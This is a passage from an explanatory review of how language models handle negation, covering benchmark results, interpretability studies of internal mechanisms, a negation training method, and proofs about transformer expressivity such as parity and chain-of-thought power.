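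Many of the errors in this study had little to do with negation. Hasan and colleagues measured accuracy separately on questions where "yes" was right and questions where "no" was right, and took the lower of the two. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50 percent on this measure, because most strongly favoured one answer. The models ranked in much the same order when the researchers left out all the negated questions. The researchers turned off written reasoning wherever they could and scored the first word of the reply, so these results are for immediate answers.

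### Does reasoning make answers more consistent?

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026), includes a closer comparison of models with and without reasoning. Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and has the chance to rob a store. Each model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store." It also responded to two longer versions, including "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store."

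Elkins and Chun counted agreeing with a "should" statement or disagreeing with a "should not" statement as endorsing the action. If $P_f$ is the share of endorsements under wording $f$, their Negation Sensitivity Index is

$$\mathrm{NSI}=\max_f P_f-\min_f P_f$$

A model scores 0 if its rate of endorsement is the same under every wording, and 1 if the rate reverses completely. xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. The models had to give their decision before their explanation, so writing the explanation couldn't improve the decision. A reasoning model can work through the question before it starts its reply, which may be why it did better. But this is a single pair of models, and their margins of error overlap. The index also includes the longer wordings, which change more than the negation.

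The other scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.86 for two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. As a group, the four small open models agreed with "should" statements 24 percent of the time and with "should not" statements 23 percent of the time. They disagreed with most statements of both kinds, much like the models in García-Ferrero and colleagues' study that answered "false" to nearly every negated sentence.

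Some apparent reversals were not real changes of opinion. Two trained annotators labelled 198 responses. The scoring method had counted 102 of these as endorsements, but the annotators found that 39 of the 102 were not. In 25 of those 39, the model's reasoning opposed the action. The prompt did not define what "disagree" referred to, so a model that disapproved of robbery might have answered "disagree" to "He should not rob the store." Elkins and Chun therefore treat the automatic scores as upper limits.

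### Which part of the sentence does "not" apply to?

A model can notice a negation and still apply it to the wrong part of a sentence. *Thunder-NUBench* (So, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,261 multiple-choice questions. For example, the full negation of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is "He did not submit the report or did not attend the meeting", because failing to do either one makes the original false. A tempting wrong choice is "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting", which negates only one part. The other wrong choices are a paraphrase and a statement that conflicts with the original without negating it.

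The models could reply only with the letter of the option they chose. The table shows their accuracy when given a short definition of full negation and when given step-by-step instructions for forming one.

| Model | Short definition | Step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.1% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.6% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.7% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0% | 76.1% |
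| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.8% | 51.4% |

Eleven people with a strong command of English answered a sample of 50 questions with the step-by-step instructions. They averaged 78 percent, with scores from 58 to 96 percent. The best models of 2025 beat this average without writing out any reasoning. Answering immediately therefore does not always prevent a model from handling negation, at least when the prompt defines the task and the correct answer is one of the choices.

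The test partly measures how well a model follows So and colleagues' definition. For example, they negate both halves of a sentence joined by "and", but only the main clause of one joined by "while". That may be one reason people found it hard. Still, Llama-3.1-8B's errors show a clear pattern. In 66 to 88 percent of them, depending on the setup, it picked the sentence with the negation in the wrong place.

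With the step-by-step instructions, ten worked examples raised Llama's score from 51 to 65 percent, and fine-tuning on 3,772 sentences and their negations raised it to 73 percent. The 2025 paper on negated text and hallucination found that worked examples did not eliminate errors with negation, but they clearly reduced errors in So and colleagues' test. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 91.5 to 82.5 percent when its prompt included ten examples as well as the step-by-step instructions.

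### What about "do not mention X"?

Developers often give deployed models rules such as "do not mention competitors". None of these five studies tested whether models obey such rules, and Elkins and Chun say their results may not extend to instructions. The failure rate could be higher than in these tests, because a prohibition applies to every sentence of a reply and a single mistake violates it. It could also be lower, because a prohibition has an obvious purpose and the model can comply by saying almost anything else. A model that repeats "New Delhi" when asked what is not the capital of India might easily keep New Delhi out of a travel guide when told to.

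Claude Sonnet 5 and the GPT-5.6 models are the newest models these studies tested, and developers have since released stronger ones. The table shows how well the tested models handled each kind of negation.

| Kind of negation | Status | Best evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" with a specified logical meaning | Solved for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at one program size; unsolved for three older open models | 100%, against 31–74% | The prompt names the meaning, and models can write out steps |
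| Negating a whole sentence rather than one part | Mostly solved for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5; unsolved for most open models tested | 88–94%, against 76% or less for open models without examples or fine-tuning | Multiple choice, with a definition or instructions and an immediate answer |
| Negative prefixes, as in "Is it incorrect that...?" | Partly solved | 92% for Gemma 4-31B, and 78–79% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 | Immediate yes-or-no answers |
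| "Is it not correct that...?" | Unclear, because the question is ambiguous | 18–37% for the same three models | Immediate yes-or-no answers |
| "Should" and "should not" | Fairly consistent in GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 with reasoning; inconsistent in small open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Index of 0.18–0.20, against 0.64–0.86 | Decision before explanation; the index also reflects other changes of wording |
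| "What is not the capital of India?" | Unsolved for all eight models tested | Answers changed 29–63% of the time | Odd questions; reasoning settings of the closed models unclear |
| "Do not mention X" | Not tested in these studies | None | None |

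## What happens inside a model that reads "not"?

A model that answers "New Delhi" to "What is not the capital of India?" may have missed the "not", or it may have registered it and still scored "New Delhi" highest. Tests of outputs rarely separate these possibilities, so two studies from 2026 traced the computation inside open models. Both found that models usually register "not" but that something else outweighs it, though their explanations of what outweighs it differ.

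### How researchers look inside

One method is activation patching. Researchers run a model on two prompts that differ by one word, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and save the output of each part of the network. They then run the second prompt again but replace one part's output with its saved output from the first. If the model's preference flips from "dog" to "frog", that part carries information the model needs to handle the "not".

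Ablation means switching off part of a model to see what changes. Zhou and colleagues did this to attention by letting the last position in a prompt attend only to itself and to the first token, a marker with no content. This stops attention from bringing in information from other words. It doesn't disturb the network too much, because their six models already put 64 to 80 percent of the last position's attention on these two tokens.

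A third method, the logit lens, translates activations into words. Researchers take the final matrix that normally produces the logits, apply it to a vector from the middle of the network, and see which words get the highest logits. This can suggest what a layer contributes, but later layers may never use that information, so researchers need patching or ablation to test the suggestion.

### Registering "not" and answering wrongly anyway

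Zhou and colleagues put 162 questions into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. Each pair has one correct answer for the plain version ("frog") and one for the negated version ("dog"), and a model passes if it gives the correct one the higher logit. In this test, negation sensitivity means that

$$\ell_{\text{not}}(\text{dog})-\ell_{\text{not}}(\text{frog})>\ell_{\text{indeed}}(\text{dog})-\ell_{\text{indeed}}(\text{frog})$$

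Here $\ell$ is a word's logit after each version of the prompt. The table shows results for six base models with roughly 7 billion weights each. For the last column, the researchers switched off attention at the last position from a certain layer onwards.

| Model | Plain prompts | Negated prompts | Sensitivity | Negated, late attention off | Off from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
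| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

The model shifts the balance in the right direction 95 percent of the time, so it is not ignoring "not" and guessing, even though its score is near 50 percent. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a single correct answer for each prompt. When they averaged over several correct and incorrect answers, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 53 and 64 percent, still far below accuracy on plain ones.

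Switching off attention in the later layers helped every model without changing any weights, so those layers were interfering with a better answer that the network had already begun to compute. However, Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured the gains, which probably inflates those gains a little. Even with the gains, the models got almost a third of the negated prompts wrong.

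To find out where the better answer comes from, they traced the computation in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. In the early layers, attention carries "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier that saw only the model's numbers at the position of "amphibian" could almost always tell whether the prompt contained "not", even on prompts outside its training set.

In the middle layers, attention carries the combined meaning of "not" and the words after it to the end of the prompt. The logit lens showed that attention favoured "solid" when the prompt mentioned something that was not a gas, "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". The model must have combined "not" with the words that follow to reach these answers, and a purely additive model can't do that.

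Zhou and colleagues call this construction. They contrast it with suppression, in which a model only lowers the scores of words related to "gas". They used another language model to check the ten most favoured words at each of nine layers, and it identified at least one word related to the negated meaning for more than 80 percent of prompts. It also identified words related to the original concept among the most disfavoured words for more than 30 percent. They conclude that models use both processes but rely more on construction. The 80 percent may be too high, because the search covered up to 90 words per prompt and the instructions allowed loose matches, such as "remaining" for "not biodegradable".

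Ablation gives stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off attention around layer 14 of Llama 3.1, where the constructed words were most common, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply. Accuracy rose when they switched off attention around layer 17, and changed little when they did so in much later layers. The process that handles "not" and the shortcut that undoes it are therefore only a few layers apart.

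Finally, feed-forward networks in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn the constructed meaning into specific answers. After the prompt "Here is a list of operating systems that are not open source:", one component at layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The evidence for this step is the weakest, because the researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found interpretable components for only eight.

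They also tested copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in pre-training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early on, then rose and levelled off, while the model was sensitive to negation from an early stage. We would expect this if a model learned which words go together before it learned to give "not" enough weight. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar dip and recovery when they compared small models with larger ones. OLMo 2's design stayed the same throughout, so the fall and recovery must have come from training. These copies had not yet been post-trained, so post-training can't have created the shortcut.

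### Weaker recall and a favourite substitute

Yoon and colleagues studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", mainly in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3-12B, and reached a different explanation. They first looked at cases where the model successfully changed its answer.

Patching showed that "not" works mostly through other words. In layers 8 to 11, information about "not" reaches "the capital of", the words that specify the kind of answer needed. In layers 22 to 25, information from those words and others reaches the end of the prompt. The direct route from "not" to the end had almost no effect.

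"Not" then changed the vector at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction whatever the question was about. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the changes had an average similarity of 0.85 to their mean. Such a uniform signal can't specify "Paris" for one question and "blue" for another, so later layers must supply the alternative. Yoon and colleagues identified three changes in those layers:

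- Some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens recall of "Madrid". In successful cases, one head at layer 31 cut its attention to such words from 36 to 9 percent.
- Other heads promote the general category, in this case cities.
- A small set of feed-forward neurons promotes particular members of the category, such as "Paris".

To test this, they reset five of the heads and 256 of the neurons to the values they had without "not". This moved the balance between the original and new answers 35 percent of the way back to where it stood for the plain question. Resetting randomly chosen heads and neurons moved it only about 2 percent.

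The neurons tended to promote the same few candidates within a category, whatever the original answer was. When the researchers pushed the model's internal state in the direction that negation usually moves it for a given category, the model's most common answer to negated questions became more likely. This is better evidence that models have default answers than the answer counts, which were partly circular. It also explains one type of failure. If the default city is Paris, the process that works for a negated question about Spain will fail for one about France.

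Failures can also happen because the changes are too weak. When Gemma repeated its answer, the head at layer 31 reduced its attention only from 38 to 17 percent. On questions where models had repeated themselves, Yoon and colleagues doubled the neurons' response to "not" and removed what selected heads contributed from words like "Spain". The original answer then disappeared in 42 percent of Gemma 3-12B's failures, and in 33 to 46 percent across the four models analysed. For Gemma 3-12B, nearly all of this effect came from changing the neurons. But the test measured only whether the original answer disappeared, so some of the new answers may have been nonsense.

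### Where do the two accounts differ?

In both accounts, information about "not" passes through other words on its way to the end of the prompt, the original answer loses support, and alternatives gain it. Models fail because this change, though present, is too small.

The two accounts differ mainly about what goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues blame a separate shortcut in later attention that promotes words associated with the negated concept. Yoon and colleagues find a weakness in the negation process itself, which promotes an alternative without reliably ensuring that it differs from the answer to avoid. The accounts also differ on whether the model finds an alternative by building a new meaning from "not gas" or by falling back on a stock answer.

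The choice of prompts may explain much of this. "Not a gas" leaves "solid" and "liquid", so a model can build something specific from it, but "not the capital of Spain" leaves almost every city, so it's reasonable to pick a stock answer. Zhou and colleagues used four templates, compared two preselected answers and tested only base models, because they wanted to study what pre-training produces. Yoon and colleagues used questions from six datasets and let the models write their own answers.

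A single model may handle different versions of a task in different ways. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for circuits, the sets of parts that together carry out a task, in three models. They used four simple tasks, none of them about negation, and varied the wording, complexity or subject matter. Each variant's circuit also explained the model's behavior on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. A circuit for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" may therefore explain little about how the same model handles "What is not the capital of Spain?"

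### How well do the accounts predict failures?

Yoon and colleagues' account better predicts which questions a model will get wrong. It fits the link between confidence and repetition, although the strength of that link varied between models. It also fits the effect of favourite answers, which appeared in 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset. Zhou and colleagues identify layers that cause errors, but they offer no comparable test of which questions those layers will cause a model to get wrong.

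However, the link between confidence and failure is incomplete. If a strong memory of "Madrid" overpowers the suppression, the heads that recall "Madrid" should support it more strongly in the cases that fail. Yoon and colleagues measured this support on the plain questions and did not find this in any of the four models. In Gemma 3-4B, support was lower in the failures. The extra support for the original answer may come from elsewhere, possibly from the late attention that Zhou and colleagues identified, but neither study tested this.

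The account also fits some models better than others. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the common "negation direction" from the vector at the end of negated prompts. If this direction carries the negation, removing it should bring back the answer the model gave without "not". The table shows how often this happened, and how far the balance between the two answers moved back towards where it was.

| Model | Layer | Matches before removal | Matches after removal | Shift in balance |
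|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% | −1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% | 0.5% |

The effect was clear in both Gemma models. The balance hardly moved in Llama or Qwen, although Qwen returned to its original answer somewhat more often. Layer 24 may have been the wrong layer to test in Llama, since the direction had its largest effect at layer 13. In a follow-up on factual questions, removing the direction at layer 14 moved Llama's balance by 21 percent. But the follow-up also repeated the removal for every token of the answer, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In Qwen, removal at layer 16 moved the balance by only 5 percent. A single direction therefore describes negation well in Gemma, plausibly in Llama at the right layer, and poorly in Qwen.

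### Training a stronger response to "not"

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). If the model's response to "not" is in the right direction but too weak, training should make it stronger, especially where the model was most confident. The method takes the original model's logits for the first token of the answer, with and without "not", and extends the difference:

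$$\tilde z=z_{\text{plain}}+\beta\,(z_{\text{not}}-z_{\text{plain}}),\qquad \beta\ge 1$$

It uses the smallest $\beta$, up to 20, at which some other token beats the original answer by as much as the original answer had beaten its closest rival. Suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 6 on the plain question and by 1 on the negated one. "Not" has cut the lead by 5, so the extended lead is $6-5\beta$. For "Paris" to lead by 6, $\beta$ must be 2.4. If "Madrid" had led by only 2 at first, the same cut of 5 would have put "Paris" 3 ahead, and $\beta$ could stay at 1.

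Softmax turns these extended logits into target probabilities $\tilde p$. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{not}})\,\|\,\tilde p\right)\right]+4\,\mathcal L_{\text{orig}}$$

The first term measures how far the model's probabilities for the negated question $x_{\text{not}}$ are from the target. The second penalises changes to the model's answers to plain questions, so that it still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain.

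The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B on about 15,000 pairs of questions from PopQA, a dataset of facts, and compared ALiT with three existing methods. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer when the question contains a negation. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the model to prefer another answer to the original. Standard fine-tuning trains it to give a particular alternative, which the researchers drew at random from the answers to similar questions. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for PopQA and the second is for five other datasets. "Right kind" is the share of changed answers that were the kind of thing the question asked for, such as a city. "Variety" is the share of answers other than the most common one in each category.

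| Method | Answer changed | Right kind | Variety | General ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.1% / 46.9% | 99.7% / 96.6% | 90.9% / 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 96.6% / 85.0% | 99.9% / 97.6% | 86.5% / 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.9% / 89.4% | 54.0% / 57.7% | 75.2% / 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 96.8% / 86.5% | 100% / 99.1% | 8.0% / 39.1% | 77.0% |
| DPO | 100% / 99.2% | 42.8% / 52.6% | 73.6% / 83.7% | 77.4% |

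DPO and unlikelihood training changed the most answers, but about half of their new answers were the wrong kind of thing. On PopQA, the model gave a changed answer of the right kind about 43 percent of the time after DPO, down from 58 percent before training. Both methods heavily penalise the original answer, and a model can avoid that penalty by saying almost anything else.

Standard fine-tuning kept answers in the right category but made them nearly identical, probably because its training answers were random. No feature of the question predicts which city comes next, so the model learns one overall ranking of cities and always gives the top one. When the original answer was already the model's top-ranked answer, standard fine-tuning lowered the answer change rate from 34 to 19 percent.

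ALiT avoided most of these side effects, but the improvement on questions where the original answer is the favourite is uncertain. The paper gives rates of 40 percent for these questions and 67 percent for the others, and both are hard to reconcile with overall rates of 85 and 97 percent.

These results count strongly against an architectural cause for this type of failure. Training made only small corrections to the existing weight matrices, so the same network can handle most of these questions with slightly different weights, and a modest amount of training found them. ALiT's targets came from amplifying the model's own response to "not", so the model already had much of what it needed to choose a suitable alternative.

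The experiment doesn't show that Gemma learned what negation means. All six datasets used the same four expressions of negation, and in nearly all the questions the negation changed the right answer. A model that learned to avoid its first choice whenever it saw one of these expressions would score just as well, but it would fail on "If it's not Barcelona, what is the capital of Spain?", where the answer is still Madrid. Yoon and colleagues trained only one model with ALiT and did not report whether its internal process had changed in kind or only become stronger. Even if more training fixes a problem, that doesn't show which part of the earlier training caused it.

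### Do these findings carry over to other models?

Zhou and colleagues studied only base models, but research on other behaviors suggests that post-training usually keeps the existing mechanisms and adjusts their strength. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models on prompts with a false statement, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." For each version, they listed the attention heads that most affected whether the model followed the prompt or its own memory. Of the heads on either list, between 60 and 82 percent were on both.

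The two versions behaved very differently, however. The base models followed the false statement 65 to 87 percent of the time, and the instruction-tuned ones 22 to 37 percent. When the researchers expanded the same falsehood into a detailed passage, both versions followed it at least 88 percent of the time. So even if the shortcut for negated prompts survives post-training, we can't use its presence in a base model to predict how often the post-trained model will fail.

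Post-training can also strengthen some parts of a mechanism and leave others nearly unchanged. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1-8B already contains heads that carry a stated opinion towards the answer. Post-training amplified those heads but hardly changed the ones that retrieve the correct answer. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a different case, in which preference training left an ability in place but made the model bypass it.

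The type of input matters too. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2-9B process web text similarly at every depth but diverge in later layers when the input is an instruction. Zhou and colleagues used sentences that resemble web text and found the shortcut in middle-to-late layers. Their findings may therefore hold when a post-trained model continues such a sentence but not when it answers a user's question.

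Separately trained models often develop similar mechanisms in different places. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined 36 small models, nine training runs at each of four sizes. Heads that attend to the previous word emerged after about 2 billion tokens of training in nearly all of them, but the heads' positions varied much more than their timing. The negation direction may therefore peak at different layers in Gemma and Llama.

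The same attention heads can also have different effects on different texts. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect of "not" in the smallest GPT-2 to a few heads in layers 4 to 6. Switching these heads off raised the researchers' score on sentences built from templates, but lowered it very slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, on the more natural sentences of xNot360. The score is also hard to interpret. It measures how much less likely a word becomes after negation, and the researchers count any drop in likelihood as a failure. But a model sensitive to negation should make "France" less likely after "Paris is not the capital of". The study gives some evidence that these heads matter, but it doesn't establish whether they help or hurt.

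*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of prohibitions, suggests that late attention doesn't always promote the wrong answer. Rana gave the post-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 short prompts and told it to answer each in one word other than the obvious one. The model used the forbidden word in 5 percent of attempts when that word's probability without the ban was below 20 percent, and in 44 percent when it was at least 80 percent. This matches Yoon and colleagues' finding about confidence. But many of the prompts, such as "The capital of France is", have no good alternative answer, so the rates probably overstate how often a model would break such a rule in ordinary writing.

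In the last few layers, feed-forward networks pushed towards the forbidden word and attention pushed against it. When the model failed, the feed-forward networks pushed harder and attention opposed them less. Zhou and colleagues found nearly the reverse in the base version of Qwen2.5, where switching off attention in the last six layers improved accuracy. The contrast could be due to post-training, the wording of the task or the difference in methods, and no experiment has yet separated these explanations. Rana also found that replacing the attention output of any single layer had little effect, so attention may not be decisive here. But switching off attention in the last layers, which helped the base model complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", could make the post-trained model more likely to say a forbidden word.

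## What do proofs about transformers rule out?

Findings about the internals of one trained model may not hold for another. A proof can cover every setting of the weights, including any that post-training might reach, so it can support a much stronger architectural argument. The best-known proofs about transformers concern parity, which is closely related to negation.

The sentence "It is not the case that it is not the case that Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true because its two negations cancel. A third negation would make it false, so a reader evaluating such a sentence only has to know whether the number of negations is odd or even. This is the parity task, with negations in place of ones. Hahn (2019) pointed out this connection in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* and argued that a model that can't compute parity can't evaluate logical formulas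 accurately either.

### How much can one word change the output?

Hahn's strongest result is about hard attention, a simplified version in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. No such transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length. Hahn's proof works by fixing a small share of the input symbols so that the heads attend to them. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however many there are, while parity depends on all of them. But Hahn notes that a hard-attention model can check whether a string contains any zeros, since a head only has to find one. It could find a single "not" in the same way.

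Real transformers use soft attention, the weighted average in the formula from Vaswani and colleagues. Hahn proved a weaker result for these transformers. Changing any one of the $n$ input tokens except the last changes the final vector the model uses to make its prediction by at most a constant divided by $n$.

The argument starts from the attention scores. If all scores lie between $-A$ and $A$, the largest weight that a head can give to one position is

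$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+(n-1)e^{-A}}\;\le\;\frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

In the first layer, a changed token therefore shifts the average at every other position by at most a constant divided by $n$. The feed-forward network can magnify this shift by at most a fixed factor. The vector at the changed token's own position may change a lot, but attention in the next layer again gives that position only a small weight. Each layer makes the constant larger, but the number of layers is fixed, so the total shift still shrinks like $1/n$.

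The proof assumes that the layers and weights stay the same as the input grows, that the position vectors stay bounded, and that a small change to the input of any step causes only a small change in its output. Under these assumptions, flipping one digit of a long string barely changes the model's probabilities, although it changes the string's parity. As strings get longer, the model's confidence in its answer falls towards 50%.

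At ordinary lengths, the size of the constant matters. If a head spreads its attention evenly, changing one of two tokens replaces half of the average, and changing one of 1,000 replaces a thousandth of it. But a head can also concentrate its attention on a few tokens. If scores range from −5 to 5, one token can get more than 99.99 percent of the weight when $n=2$, and still 96 percent when $n=1{,}000$. The maximum falls to 2 percent only at about a million tokens. An ordinary sentence has a few dozen tokens and one or two negations, so a head can give "not" nearly all of its attention. Parity over 1,000 digits is harder because the heads have to take every digit into account.

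The bound also limits only how confident the model can be. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 50.1 percent still answers correctly if it picks the more probable answer.

### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that a transformer can compute parity for strings of any length. They set the weights of a two-layer encoder by hand. Let $k$ be the number of ones, and let $n$ be the length of the string plus one, because the model adds a token at the start. The network works as follows:

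1. The first attention layer gives every position equal weight, so its average contains the share of ones, $k/n$.
2. At each position $i$, the feed-forward network computes $\max(0,k-i-1)-2\max(0,k-i)+\max(0,k-i+1)$, divided by $n$. Apart from the division, this is 1 when $i=k$ and 0 at every other position, so it marks position $k$.
3. In the second attention layer, one head favours odd-numbered positions and another favours even-numbered ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives a positive number if the marked position is odd and a negative one if it is even.

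If $n$ is even, the final score and the probability of "odd" are

$$s=(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^{2}},\qquad P(\text{odd})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With $c=1$, the network gives the right answer a probability of about 52.4 percent for a string of three digits and 50.00004 percent for one of 999. It is barely confident, as Hahn's bound requires, but it is always right. Chiang and Cholak also ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 digits and it made no mistakes.

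They then removed the loss of confidence by using layer normalisation, a standard transformer step that subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the only non-zero entries are $s$ and $-s$, the result depends on the sign of $s$ but not its size. A tiny change in $s$ around zero can therefore change the output a lot, which breaks Hahn's smoothness assumption. In practice, software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, confidence still falls as strings get longer, though less than it does without normalisation.

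The construction shows that some weights let a transformer compute parity, which refutes the strictest architectural claim, that no weights do. However, Chiang and Cholak found that transformers don't learn parity from training. Similarly, Altabaa and colleagues' small networks later failed to fit their training examples.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that the solutions are isolated, which helps explain why training misses them. When inputs are long, a tiny change to a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function usually makes it much less sensitive. In Chiang and Cholak's network, for example, $s$ is only about 0.0000015 above or below zero for a string of 999 digits. In the version without normalisation, adding 0.000002 to the final score would make the network answer "odd" every time.

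Hahn and Rofin also point out that limits on what transformers can express don't explain why some tasks are hard to learn. Hahn's earlier bound applies equally to parity and to checking whether a string starts with a 1, because a single digit can change the answer in both tasks. But transformers learn the second task well. Older recurrent networks don't have the same trouble with parity. The architecture therefore does cause the difficulty, through its effect on what training finds rather than on what the network can represent. Post-training also adjusts weights gradually, so there is little reason to expect it to find a one-pass solution that pre-training missed.

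### What lies beyond one pass?

A different kind of proof concerns which problems a transformer can solve at all, regardless of confidence. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰, if the number of digits in its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than any practical computer would use, so more precise arithmetic is unlikely to remove the limit.

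TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. The circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, together with majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as some power of the input length, but the depth stays the same. Similarly, a longer input gives a transformer more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers.

Parity belongs to TC⁰, so this bound does not rule it out. Gates of this type can test whether a string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on. For 1011, the first three tests give 1 and the fourth gives 0. Adding the results of the odd-numbered tests and subtracting those of the even-numbered ones gives $1-1+1-0=1$, which means "odd". An even number of 1s would give 0. Two stages, the tests and then the sum, are enough for a string of any length. Chiang and Cholak describe a neural network that Rumelhart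 and colleagues built on this principle in 1986.

Transformers probably can't evaluate every formula that mixes "not" with "and" and "or". To evaluate "not (p and not (q or not r))", one has to know the value of the inner bracket before the outer one. If the nesting can be arbitrarily deep, theorists expect that no circuit of fixed depth can always find the answer, but this was still a conjecture when Hahn wrote. Hahn noted that a proof that soft-attention transformers can't evaluate such formulas perfectly would settle a long-standing open problem, by showing that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class that contains it. The limit on formulas therefore depends on an assumption that most theorists accept, while the proof that transformers stay within TC⁰ does not.

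So the proofs allow a transformer to handle many stacked "not"s, but they probably rule out unlimited nesting of "not", "and" and "or". The sentences in the negation tests from 2019 to 2026 were far simpler than either. A model with dozens of layers has room to handle a few levels of nesting in one pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism more than to attention. Transformers process all positions at once, which makes it practical to train them on so much text. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that any design that developers can train at this scale will probably have similar restrictions. If they are right, a successor to the transformer that was just as parallel would have much the same limit on a single pass.

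### How much does writing buy?

A model that writes a chain of thought can spread its work over many passes. Given 1,000 stacked negations, it can take them one at a time and write down whether the count so far is odd or even. Each of the 1,000 steps is then a problem of roughly size $n=2$.

The same method works for nested formulas. Starting from "not (true and not (false or not true))", a model can write "not (true and not (false or false))", then "not (true and not false)", then "not (true and true)", then "not true" and finally "false". Each line simplifies one part of the line before. The number of lines grows with the length of the formula, but no single pass has to resolve all the nesting.

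Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power a model gains from different amounts of writing:

| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | For $n=1{,}000$ | What the model can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple of $\log n$ | Tens | Only slightly more than in one pass |
| A multiple of $n$ | Thousands | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including parity |
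| Any fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Millions or more | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. It includes sorting, multiplying matrices, finding the shortest route between two points and evaluating logical formulas. The last two rows assume a slightly more general form of layer normalisation than usual. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can use written steps to solve serial problems that would otherwise need a number of layers proportional to their length.

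In practice, errors build up over a long chain. If a model updates its tally correctly 99.9 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its final answer after 1,000 steps will be right only about 57 percent of the time, even though two errors cancel each other out.

The model must also find the right digit among 1,000 at every step, and the $1/n$ problem applies again here. If the right position scores 2 higher than all the others, it gets only 0.7 percent of the attention. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained to check the first digit of a string could have trouble with strings longer than those in training, and they fixed this by multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$. With that change, the same position would get 99.9 percent of the attention.

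### Do these limits apply to agents?

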